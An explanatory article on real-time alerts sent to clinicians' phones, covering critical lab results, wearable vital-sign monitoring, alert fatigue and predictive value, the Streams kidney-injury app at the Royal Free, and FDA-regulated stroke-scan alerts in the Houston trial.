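# Real-time patient data on physicians' mobile devices as decision support, with the physician responsible for diagnosis

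## How patient data become an alert on a physician's phone

Decision support is software that gives a clinician information, a warning or a suggestion about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician (American law uses the term more narrowly). Much of this software is built into the desktop record and appears when a doctor opens a chart. Other systems work in real time, analyzing new data as they arrive from a laboratory, a scanner or a sensor on the patient's body, so that the output can change care already under way. When the output crosses a set threshold, the software sends an unrequested message, called an alert, which in many hospitals goes to a phone. The physician who reads it still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it.

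Electronic records made phone alerts possible. By 2021, 96% of non-federal acute hospitals in the United States had them, according to *Push notifications for critical labs results* (Adhyaru, Hilburn and colleagues, 2023). Traditionally, a laboratory technician called or paged a clinician about a dangerous blood result, but sometimes reached the wrong person or never got a reply. Phone alerts are an attempt to fix these problems, though they have delivery problems of their own.

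### One blood result

Adhyaru and colleagues tested phone alerts from April to June 2019 in the medical intensive care units of Grady, a large public hospital in Atlanta. For a potassium test there, a laboratory machine measures the sample and the result goes into the electronic record. Software then compares the result with fixed limits chosen by the laboratory's leadership, a comparison anyone can check by reading the number. A result below 2.5 or above 6 milliequivalents per litre is critical, meaning that the patient is in immediate danger and the doctor must act.

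A critical result triggers a push notification to the treatment team through the record's phone app, a message to the inbox of the clinician who ordered the test, and an entry in the laboratory's queue. The physician, usually a resident, opens the result and either marks it as reviewed or defers it. If nobody responds within ten minutes, a technician makes a phone call.

The telephone remained the main route for critical results. Clinicians acknowledged 82 of 1,414 results electronically, or 5.8%, and about 61% of those acknowledgments came within five minutes. Adhyaru and colleagues offer several reasons for the low rate. New residents rotated in every month. Some doctors dismissed the notification because they already had the chart open and were treating the problem. The software sent alerts to the patient's care team, which was not always the team on call when the result came in. Bedside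 nurses had no device that could receive the alerts. Adhyaru and colleagues believe several patients got better care, but they report no outcome data.

A hospital in Nantong, China, did far better on the same measure. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, analysed 53,639 critical results from 2023 and found a median time to acknowledgement of 35 seconds. Staff acknowledged 94.57% within 15 minutes, and 1% took more than an hour. The comparison with Grady is loose, because the Nantong hospital sent these results directly through its information system, whereas Grady added phone alerts to its existing routine of calls. He, Shi and colleagues also warn that acknowledging a result is not the same as treating the patient, and they had no usable data on what clinicians did next.

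### One vital sign

Software has to process continuous vital signs more than a single laboratory blood result before anyone should see a number, because the vital signs arrive all day from a patient who walks, talks and rolls over in bed.

Joshi, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Continuous Digital Monitoring of Vital Signs with a Wearable Sensor*, describe how data travel from a chest sensor that 500 acutely ill patients wore in a West London hospital in 2018 and early 2019. To measure breathing, the sensor passes a small alternating current between two electrodes, and the voltage changes as the chest expands. A chip on the sensor finds the peaks and troughs over 60 seconds, computes a median breathing rate and rejects stretches with too much noise. The sensor sends the rate by low-power radio to relay units, which forward it to a central server that can send alerts to staff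 smartphones and ward computers. If the patient leaves the ward, the sensor stores up to three hours of data and uploads them later, so those readings don't arrive in real time.

Errors enter the data before any analysis begins. The sensor's breathing rate was on average 2.7 breaths a minute lower than the nurses' count, and 95% of the differences were between 10.9 breaths below the nurses' count and 5.5 above it. Some of the difference may come from errors in the nurses' counts, since staff tend to write down the rate they expect. Even so, an alert set at 24 breaths a minute relies on a measurement that could be wrong by several breaths.

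Designers deal with this by making the software wait before it sends an alert. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* describes the same sensor with a rule that alerts staff only after a value has breached its threshold for ten consecutive minutes. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) in Copenhagen shortened the wait for larger deviations. An oxygen saturation of 92% or less had to last an hour, 88% ten minutes, 85% five minutes and 80% one minute. In recordings from 98 patients who had just gone home from hospital, the raw data gave a median of 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing artefacts, the false readings that movement or a loose sensor produces, reduced this only to 67, and adding the rules on depth and duration reduced it to 5.

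So most of the unwanted alerts came from readings that were plausible but brief or mild. Filtering out these readings also reduced the number of alerts before serious adverse events. Three patients had such an event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before the event, the unfiltered data would have produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the filtered data 0, 3 and 8, so one patient would have deteriorated without any alert. Three cases are too few to settle whether the filter is safe, and Sigvardt and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

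### From analysis to a named person

Both examples use fixed rules. A trained model instead combines many inputs, using weights learned from past patients, and outputs a probability. Someone at the hospital or the manufacturer must still choose the probability above which the phone alerts the physician. A language model can read free text and write a suggestion in sentences. These differences affect independent review, in which the clinician checks the data and reasoning behind an output before acting on it. A physician can check a potassium alert at a glance, but checking the output of a model that weighs dozens of variables may take longer than the physician has. A language model can give a fluent reason for its suggestion, but someone must still compare that reason with the record.

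The software must then find a recipient. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes specifications so that equipment from different vendors can exchange data. Its *PCD Profile Alert Communication Management Overview* divides the work of sending an alert among three components. An Alert Reporter passes on the event from the device, an Alert Manager selects the recipient, and an Alert Communicator delivers the alert to the phone. Acknowledgements can return to the source. The messages distinguish physiological alarms, such as a fast heart rate, from technical ones, such as a detached electrode. IHE describes the phone as a secondary means of notification, and the profile includes escalation to eliminate what it calls notification "black holes".

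Escalation rules differ considerably in what staff must do. At Grady, the fallback was a phone call from a technician. In *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, a language model picks the most suitable nurse for each incident seen on video, and if that nurse doesn't acknowledge the alert, it passes to the next nurse on the list. In *Remote Monitoring of Sustained Low-Efficiency Dialysis (SLED) Machines in Intensive Care Unit*, the dialysis alarm goes to a technician's phone every minute for five minutes, then every five minutes until someone clears it on the machine itself.

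Shah and Senapati (2026) report in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* that replacing one-way pagers with two-way devices raised the share of completed exchanges from as low as 19% to as high as 100% in controlled evaluations. The list of recipients also has to be right. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* describes a South African hospital where the laboratory software texted critical results automatically, but clinicians acknowledged them no sooner than results that came by telephone. Some clinicians had never registered to receive the texts.

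A nurse is often the first to respond to an alert. In *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications*, a trial of the same chest sensor, the nurse first looked for a harmless cause such as physiotherapy, then measured the vital signs again and calculated an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal values. An abnormal score triggered the hospital's usual escalation process. In such an arrangement, a physician hears of the problem only after a colleague has checked the patient in person. Ward staff in *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* acknowledged 27 of 51 alerts, after 154 minutes on average. Of the 51 alerts, 33 concerned breathing rate, the least reliable of the heart and lung readings.

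### What the phone changes

The best evidence that sending results to a phone saves time comes from a Canadian trial of alerts for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Many patients with chest pain can go home once a physician sees a normal value. The investigators randomised 26 emergency physicians, 13 of whom received troponin results on their smartphones. According to the NEJM Journal Watch summary, the median time from result to discharge across 1,105 patients was 69 minutes with the alerts and 94 without. *Smartphone Alerts for Lab Results Speed ED Discharge* points out that physicians need not act at once, but they know sooner that the result is ready and can stop refreshing a computer screen. However, Adhyaru and colleagues note that the total stay in the emergency department did not change.

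*Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* (Koziatek, Swartz and colleagues, 2019) reports gains of similar size in three New York emergency departments, where clinicians ordering a test could ask for a notification on their phone or watch. After an abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for possible clots, the median time to ordering a scan was 6 minutes with a notification and 14 without. This is weaker evidence than the trial because clinicians chose when to use the feature. They used it in 2.7% of visits, and about four fifths of the notifications were for 15 people, who may have been quicker than their colleagues anyway.

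An alert on a phone leaves out context. If it shows a potassium of 6.4, the doctor needs other parts of the record, or a second blood test, to find out whether the kidneys are failing, which drugs the patient takes, and whether red cells burst in the tube and released their potassium into the sample. Checking the record is slower on a small screen, and the doctor may be with another patient. Alerts also interrupt work. Nurses in *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* said they already had too many distractions and wanted only fully reliable alarms.

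### How often an alert is right

Alerts cannot be fully reliable, and even a good test produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 patients who do not have it. Of the 114 patients flagged, 98 would therefore be false alerts.

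| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

A physician who receives an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. This probability is the positive predictive value. Here it is 14%, because 16 of the 114 alerts are true and the other 98 are false. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same software would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a predictive value of 67%. A physician therefore can't judge how far to trust an alert from sensitivity and specificity alone, even when the manufacturer reports them accurately. A stricter threshold would reduce the 98 false alerts in the first example, but the software would usually miss more than 4 patients. Missed patients are a more serious problem if staff come to take the absence of an alert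 as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias, the over-reliance on automated advice.

Real-time software checks a patient repeatedly, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over time. Suppose each hourly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a healthy patient. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 24 hours is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. The patient therefore has about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day, and about a 52% chance in three days.

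In practice, successive checks on the same patient are correlated. A patient with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is normally 91% will still be at 91% an hour later. A loose sensor stays loose until someone fixes it, and a model that runs hourly may use the same blood result eight times. In the Copenhagen data, a few patients generated much of the alert total, and the software repeated an alert after ten minutes if the deviation persisted. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is still 0.24 per healthy patient per day in the example, but it concentrates them in fewer patients. In the extreme case, 1% of patients set off an alarm at every check and the other 99% never do. A nurse caring for one of the 1% then gets 24 false alarms a day from that patient, and will probably have stopped paying attention to them by the time something is wrong.

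Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that did not matter. Shah and Senapati cite research in which only 10–20% of clinical alarms needed any intervention. In the worst form, in their account, clinicians have come to assume that the next alarm will be harmless too, so they never actively dismiss it. In an override, by contrast, a clinician considers the output and decides not to follow it. Shah and Senapati also cite 98 serious alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal, listed for 2009 to 2012 in the database of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

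### Who diagnoses, and who answers for it

An alert is rarely a diagnosis. Software that finds a potassium above 6 or a probable clot on a scan is detecting something present now. Triage ranks patients by urgency. Prediction estimates the chance of a future event, such as a transfer to intensive care. Diagnosis identifies the disease that explains the patient's findings, and a high potassium fits several. According to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the association's October 2026 framework likewise says that clinicians should first identify the software's function, and it lists monitoring, triage, recommendation and diagnosis separately.

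Responsibility is the duty to make a decision properly and to answer for it professionally. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes another framework from the same association, written with the Digital Medicine Society, under which physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate a patient for harm, and it doesn't always accompany a failure of responsibility. A physician who ignores a correct alert has failed in a responsibility even if the patient recovers and no claim follows. A hospital whose software sends the alert to a doctor on holiday may be liable although no physician there made a bad decision. The usual test in a malpractice claim against a physician is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. Becker's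 Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of November 2025 in which fewer than one in ten countries in the European region had liability standards for errors by AI systems.

### How much the software may do alone

Systems differ in how much they leave to the physician. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this. Each level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The potassium examples below illustrate the levels and are not from the paper.

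| Level | Name | With a high potassium |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The phone shows the value and marks it critical |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The message suggests a repeat test and a heart tracing |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software drafts the order and sends it once the physician approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software orders the repeat test itself, within limits set beforehand |
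| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software adjusts treatment as results arrive, with no approval of each step |

In Liu and Liu's scale, software at A2 begins to prepare actions that it can carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that patient before release. At A3, this case-by-case authorisation is no longer required. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a system. Their worked classifications don't show that any system is reliable.

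Other papers use different classifications. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts alerts one level below recommendations. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks by clinical risk, ease of verifying the output and urgency, and reserves for physicians the high-stakes judgments with time-critical consequences. Urgency is harder to read from the A0 to A4 scale. In a time-critical decision, the clinician is unlikely to have time for independent review, so an A2 system may work much like an A3 one. A physician who taps "approve" between two patients without opening the chart has released the order but has hardly given the informed authorisation that Liu and Liu require.

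## The Streams kidney-injury app in London

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Common causes are dehydration, severe infection and drugs that harm the kidneys. English laboratories detected 710,532 episodes in 2024, and 16.6% of the people affected died within 30 days of the first warning, according to the UK Renal Registry's *Acute kidney injury (AKI) in England* (2025). Many were already seriously ill, so the kidney injury did not cause all of these deaths. A patient can look fairly well at first, and the earliest sign may be an unread blood result.

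Streams was a phone app meant to get that result to a kidney specialist within minutes. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built it with the Royal Free Hospital, a large teaching hospital in north London. Staff there began using it on the wards in January 2017.

### The NHS rule

The blood test measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Normal levels differ from person to person, so a single result can be misleading. Since March 2015, NHS England has required hospital laboratories to apply a fixed rule that compares each new result with the patient's earlier ones.

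*Using a linked database for epidemiology across the primary and secondary care divide* (Johnson, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation. The software divides the new result by each of two reference values, the lowest result from the past 7 days and the median of results from 8 to 365 days ago, and keeps the higher ratio.

| Higher ratio | Alert |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5, but creatinine has risen by more than 26 micromoles per litre within 48 hours | Stage 1 |
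| 1.5 to below 2 | Stage 1 |
| 2 to below 3 | Stage 2 |
| 3 or more, or at least 1.5 with a creatinine of 354 or more | Stage 3 |

Suppose a man had results of 78, 80 and 85 over the past year, 96 three days ago and 168 today. The ratio is 168 ÷ 96 = 1.75 against the week's lowest value and 168 ÷ 80 = 2.1 against the median of the older results. The higher ratio gives a stage 2 alert. If the laboratory had no results older than a week, the same blood sample would produce only a stage 1 alert.

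A patient with no earlier results gets no alert. When Johnson and colleagues ran the rule on the records of 642,337 adults in Hampshire, only 27.4% had the two results required. The rule also produces false alarms in people with chronic kidney disease, whose creatinine is always high. If such a patient's creatinine rises from 250 to 278 in a day, the increase of 28 is only 11%, but it exceeds the threshold of 26 and triggers a stage 1 alert.

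Streams applied this rule and used no machine learning. DeepMind explains in *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* that it applied in 2015 for ethical approval to develop a better algorithm with the Royal Free's data. Clinicians there convinced DeepMind's staff that a better algorithm alone would not solve their most urgent problem. They needed to get a warning to someone who would act on it, so DeepMind dropped the research and built the app.

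### From the result to the bedside

Before Streams, the doctor who had ordered a blood test usually read the results in a batch at the end of the day, on a desktop computer. The laboratory might telephone the ward about a suspicious creatinine result, and the ward team could page a kidney specialist if it wanted help. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) calls the telephone step cumbersome and possibly unreliable.

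The Streams software checked each creatinine result immediately and sent any alert to hospital-owned iPhones used by a response team, separate from the doctors already treating the patient. A nephrology registrar, a doctor in specialist training, was on site day and night and usually responded first. A consultant nephrologist received the same alerts but did not review them after midnight unless someone called. Specialist nurses who look after deteriorating patients received only the stage 2 and 3 alerts. During the evaluation, 47 people shared six phones.

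The app showed the alert along with the creatinine trend, any dangerous complication such as high potassium, earlier episodes of kidney injury and past diagnoses. Responders could check the calculation on the phone and judge whether it made sense for the patient. They usually had time to do this because they were advised to review patients within two hours, and had to do so immediately only if the patient was at high risk or had life-threatening complications.

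If the alert looked genuine and important, the responder went to the bedside and worked through a standard protocol. Treatment depends on the cause: fluids for dehydration, antibiotics for infection, relieving a blocked urinary tract, or stopping a harmful drug. The completed protocol went into the patient's paper notes with a sticker listing what the nurses should do. The app sent another alert if the injury worsened or had not resolved after 48 hours.

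The software therefore played a small part in the diagnosis. It calculated a stage from 1 to 3, and clinicians decided whether the injury was real, what had caused it and how to treat it. The original team remained responsible for the patient's care, although the nephrologists occasionally took over.

### Faster recognition

Two papers from 2019 report patient outcomes. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, by Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, covers patients who arrived at the emergency department with kidney injury. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* covers those whose alerts occurred elsewhere in the hospital. Some of the evaluators were paid advisers to DeepMind, and Connell became a full-time employee there in May 2018, though the second paper states that the company took no part in collecting or analysing the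 data.

The clearest improvement was in recognizing kidney injury. Trainee doctors with no connection to the project read the notes of 508 emergency cases at the Royal Free. They found that staff had failed to record the kidney injury in 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) from January to September 2016, and in 8 of 242 (3.3%) in the same months of 2017. The laboratory did not release results significantly faster in 2017, so the improvement came after the results were ready.

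The reviewers who produced these percentages had no notes from a comparison hospital. They sampled the three stages of severity equally, whereas about 60% of emergency alerts at the Royal Free were stage 1, so 12.4% is not the share of all cases that staff used to miss. They also counted an injury as recognised when someone wrote it in the notes. The response team's protocol sheet would presumably count, so recognition could appear to improve even where the treating doctor had already noticed the injury.

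The median time to stopping or adjusting a harmful drug also fell, from 207.5 to 145 minutes, in a comparison of 28 patients with 43. The median time to treating infection and dehydration fell from 114 to 100 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For patients outside the emergency department, the median time for a specialist to open an alert on the phone was 14 minutes. Half of these alerts took longer, and a quarter took an hour or more. These times did not include any visit to the bedside. But the press release from Royal Free London, the trust that runs the hospital, said clinicians could now respond to urgent cases in "14 minutes or less". Nobody had measured the equivalent delay under the old system.

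### Kidney recovery

The main outcome in both papers was recovery, meaning a creatinine level no higher than 120% of the patient's baseline by discharge. The evaluators compared May 2016 to January 2017, before the app, with May to September 2017, when it was in full use. Two evaluators checked all the alerts by hand and kept only genuine cases.

They analysed the weekly recovery rates as an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend to the weeks before a change and another to the weeks after it, so that it doesn't credit the change with an improvement already under way. For a single hospital, the model can be written as:

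log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × after + c × week + d × (after × week)

Here p is the share of patients who recover, and "after" is 0 before the app and 1 once it is in use. The coefficient b measures any sudden jump at the app's introduction, and d measures any change in the slope. The evaluators also modelled recovery at Barnet General, a smaller hospital in the same trust that did not have Streams. If recovery had improved equally at both hospitals, the app would probably not be the reason.

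The results below are odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| | Emergency department | Elsewhere in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in recovery at the Royal Free | 1.03 (0.56 to 1.87) | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71) |
| Difference from the jump at Barnet | 1.10 (0.48 to 2.53) | 1.24 (0.53 to 2.92) |

Neither group shows a jump in recovery. The recovery trend among emergency patients improved at the Royal Free, but this change did not differ significantly from the change at Barnet, and the improvement was no longer significant once the evaluators adjusted for differences between patients.

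The intervals are wide. If 70% of patients outside the emergency department recovered before the app was introduced, an interval of 0.58 to 1.71 would be compatible with a recovery rate of about 58% to 80% afterwards. The evaluation did not find a benefit, but it could not rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

Among patients outside the emergency department, the average cost of an admission fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet, with an interval from £222 to £4,024. This figure excludes the cost of the technology. The saving is hard to explain, because no single component of cost changed significantly and these patients stayed longer at both hospitals. Cardiac arrests across the whole Royal Free also fell sharply, but they fell at Barnet too, and the difference between the hospitals was not significant.

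### Why recovery might not follow

Creatinine rises only after the kidneys have been damaged, sometimes days later. An emergency patient may also have been ill at home for some time before the first blood test. Even a specialist who reads the result 11 minutes after it appears may therefore be able to prevent further damage but not reverse the damage already done.

The improvement in recognition also directly affected few patients. In the case notes, the share of missed injuries fell by about 9 percentage points. Even if recognising a missed injury raised that patient's chance of recovery by 20 points, a very large effect, overall recovery would rise by less than 2 points, far too little for this evaluation to detect. Patients whose injury staff would have noticed anyway might benefit from earlier treatment, but for infection and dehydration, treatment came 14 minutes earlier at the median.

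Connell and colleagues add that the Royal Free was already doing fairly well. Before the app, 15.0% of its emergency patients with kidney injury died within 30 days, compared with 18.1% for all cases nationally. Barnet was running its own projects on sepsis and deteriorating patients, which may have hidden an effect of Streams in the comparison. The season could have made the app look more effective than it was. The period before the app included autumn and winter months, while the period after it ran only from May to September, and in Wales deaths after kidney injury are more common in winter.

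### The app, the team or the protocol

The Royal Free introduced the phone alert, the specialist response and the new pathway for delivering the protocol together, so the evaluation could not separate their effects. Even a clear benefit would not have shown whether a hospital would gain from buying only the app.

Randomised trials have tested some of these parts separately, with discouraging results. In a 2015 trial that Connell and colleagues cite, texting kidney-injury alerts to clinicians changed neither the care they gave nor a combined outcome of creatinine change, dialysis and death. The Royal Free's evaluators saw this as a reason to pair the alert with a specialist team.

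A larger trial by Wilson and colleagues (2021), *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. The alerts appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the others had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. That subgroup was small and the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra alert is harmless.

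Specialist advice has not clearly solved the problem either. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu and colleagues, 2024), a physician and a pharmacist wrote advice for each of 4,003 patients soon after the software detected an injury, but sent it to the treating teams of only a randomly chosen half. The same combined outcome occurred in 19.8% of patients whose teams received the advice and 18.4% of the rest. Treating teams followed only about a third of the recommendations they received. Written advice is a weaker intervention than the Royal Free's, in which a specialist could go to the bedside, so the trial does not settle whether a visiting team helps, although it makes a benefit harder to assume.

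The more recent paper *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* (2025) uses patients whom researchers had randomised to visible alerts or to silent ones that no clinician saw. The visible alert returned each time a clinician opened the chart, and stopped for 48 hours once that clinician had agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers randomised which patients had visible alerts, but not how many alerts a physician noticed, so an association between noticing alerts and medical costs is weaker evidence than the randomisation might suggest.

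National figures are inconclusive. The UK Kidney Association audited almost 1,000 adults with severe kidney injury who were admitted to hospitals in England and Wales in 2019, four years after the NHS rule became compulsory, and found little improvement in care or outcomes over the previous decade. The share of people with an episode who died within 30 days fell from 18.8% in 2022 to 16.6% in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell at every stage of severity, so a growing number of mild cases cannot fully explain the drop. The UK Renal Registry does not attribute it to alerts or any other cause.

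### What staff said

Connell, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, interviewed 19 staff, 16 of them from the response team. Many liked having results on the phone. One nephrologist thought it saved "at least a couple of hours in a day", because doctors no longer had to find a computer after seeing a patient. Staff found the alerts most useful for surgical patients, whose own doctors had other priorities. Some nurses used the earlier warning to talk about end-of-life care while patients could still take part in the decision.

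The app also created work. A nurse described days with eight or nine referrals. One nephrologist wanted to get rid of the "nonsense alerts", and another tended to dismiss every stage 1 alert and look only at the more severe ones. Dismissing stage 1 alerts was a sensible way to manage the load, but nearly 80% of episodes in England begin at stage 1, and the system was meant to detect injury early. Nephrologists also did not always know what to do for a patient whose creatinine had only just begun to rise, because their training had concentrated on severe disease.

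Responsibility became less clear in practice than on paper. Registrars worried about patients who formally belonged to another team but whose alerts now came to the registrars' phones. One suggested an explicit rule that registrars' own sick patients came first. Some nephrologists disliked giving unsolicited advice because the treating team might know a reason against it, such as heart failure in a patient who seemed to need fluids. The nurses, who were more used to turning up uninvited, found this easier.

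Junior doctors in the nephrology team did not have the app, so consultants sometimes knew the blood results first. One consultant thought this deprived the juniors of practice in following their patients' data. Responders could also see how colleagues had triaged each alert, and were surprised by how much they disagreed. The fixed rule had standardised how rises in creatinine were detected, but clinicians still differed over how to respond to them.

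### Patient data and the end of Streams

By the time these studies appeared, Streams was better known for a privacy dispute. In July 2017 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test the system. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately informed patients about this use. The ruling was against the trust, which controlled the data, and did not address the accuracy of the alerts.

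The ICO asked Royal Free London to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The trust defended the testing as a safety measure, arguing that no responsible hospital would use an app on patients without checking that it displayed their data correctly. It also said that DeepMind had used the data only on the trust's instructions and had done no AI research with them. In July 2019 the ICO accepted that the trust had done everything required.

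Google's health division took over the app and the team behind it. Imperial College Healthcare, another London trust, had begun using Streams in January 2019 to show clinicians test results on their phones. Digital Health's *Google Health's Streams app to go live at Barnet Hospital* (2020) reported that up to 60 doctors and nurses at Barnet would soon receive the kidney alerts, after which Barnet could no longer serve as a comparison hospital. Google later decided to close the app, and Imperial stopped using it at the end of July 2021. The Royal Free was still using it when MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported the closure that year.

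### Predicting the injury

DeepMind had meanwhile developed a separate model to address the delay before creatinine rises. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) describes a neural network trained on the records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model estimated a patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours and updated the estimate as new data arrived.

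On records not used in training, the model predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis. It produced two false alerts for every true one, a positive predictive value of about 33%. About 94% of the patients were men, so its accuracy in women was much less certain.

The test used past records, so no clinician received these alerts and no patient's treatment changed. DeepMind had hoped that Streams would use AI, but MobiHealthNews noted at the closure that the app had never used any, so the model did not reach patients through the app. If it had, the nephrologists who were unsure how to treat a small rise in creatinine would have received warnings about patients whose creatinine had not yet risen, and two in three of those warnings would have been false.

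## Stroke scans sent to specialists' phones

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage, usually a clot, in one of the main arteries of the brain. It is a common cause of ischaemic stroke, in which part of the brain dies for lack of blood. Doctors can try to dissolve the clot with a drug (thrombolysis) or remove it (thrombectomy). To remove it, a specialist guides a thin tube through an artery, often from the groin, up to the brain and pulls the clot out. Some of the tissue beyond the clot survives for a time on the little blood that still reaches it, so reopening the artery sooner saves more tissue.

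An early warning can therefore do more good for stroke patients than for the Royal Free's kidney patients, whose creatinine rose only after their kidneys were damaged. Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology* reproduces a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, which cites an estimate that each minute saved before thrombectomy gives the patient 4.2 more days of healthy life on average.

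Much of the delay is organisational. Nearly three quarters of stroke patients in England go first to the nearest hospital that can give thrombolysis, and most of these hospitals cannot perform a thrombectomy, as Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*. Staff there have to recognise the clot on a scan, reach a specialist elsewhere and arrange an ambulance.

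### From the scanner to the phone

Viz LVO, made by the San Francisco company Viz.ai, looks for these clots on a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries after an injection of dye. The version the FDA assessed in 2018 traced the large arteries and measured the length filled with dye. Dye can't flow past a complete blockage, so a filled length below 60 millimetres triggered an alert.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, describe how four stroke centres in the Houston area used the software. The scanner automatically sent each angiogram to a server, and the result was ready in less than five minutes on average. If the software detected a possible clot, it sent an alert to the phones of the stroke team, who all had to install the app. In the app, they could view the scan and discuss the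 patient in a secure group chat. Radiologists still read every scan, but the alert often arrived before the images appeared on the hospital's own viewing system.

### What the FDA allowed the software to do

The FDA authorised the software in February 2018 under the name ContaCT. Under its labelling, the software may only tell a specialist that a scan looks suspicious and recommend a review. The specialist may preview the scan on a phone, but the app compresses the images, and they may not be used for diagnosis. Before making any care decision, the specialist has to view the uncompressed images on a diagnostic screen, evaluate the patient and talk to the treating physician. When it announced the decision, the FDA also said that a specialist alerted by phone still needs to review the images on a clinical workstation.

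The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) turned this division of work into a regulatory category. Software in the category may notify clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It may not mark the suspected spot on the image, so the physician has to find the clot independently, and it may not remove any scan from the radiologist's queue. A later product can enter the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there. The FDA (2022) cleared Viz LVO under its present name in the same category. (Some other decision support does not count as a medical device at all under American law.)

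The FDA saw no major risk in the device because it works in parallel with normal care. If the software misses a clot, the radiologist still finds it in the usual way, so the patient is no worse off than without the software. If it raises a false alert, a specialist loses a few minutes. One of the minor risks the FDA listed was that doctors might put off reading other patients' scans to deal with an alert.

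Viz.ai supported its application with a test on 300 past scans, about half of which showed a clot. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. The company also compared notification times for 44 patients whose radiologist had recorded when they called the specialist. The software took 7 minutes on average and the radiologists took 59, but the comparison included only patients whose clot the software had found.

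### The Houston trial

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether earlier alerts led to earlier treatment. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all hospitals start without the software and switch it on one after another. The trial began in January 2021. The first hospital switched the software on after about four months, and the others followed at six-week intervals. For much of the trial, only some hospitals had alerts, which helps separate the effect of the software from the general improvement in stroke care. Hospitals work on that improvement constantly because their accreditation depends partly on treatment times.

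The investigators randomised the order, except that the academic centre went last because its many trainees needed more preparation. They decided against randomising individual patients because they feared that doctors who did not know whether to expect an alert might give worse care.

The analysis covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts were introduced and 103 after. The median time from arrival at the hospital to the start of the procedure fell from 100 to 88 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex, severity and hospital, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Adjusting for the month of the trial as well barely changed the estimate but widened the interval to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. The reduction is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the trial included only four hospitals.

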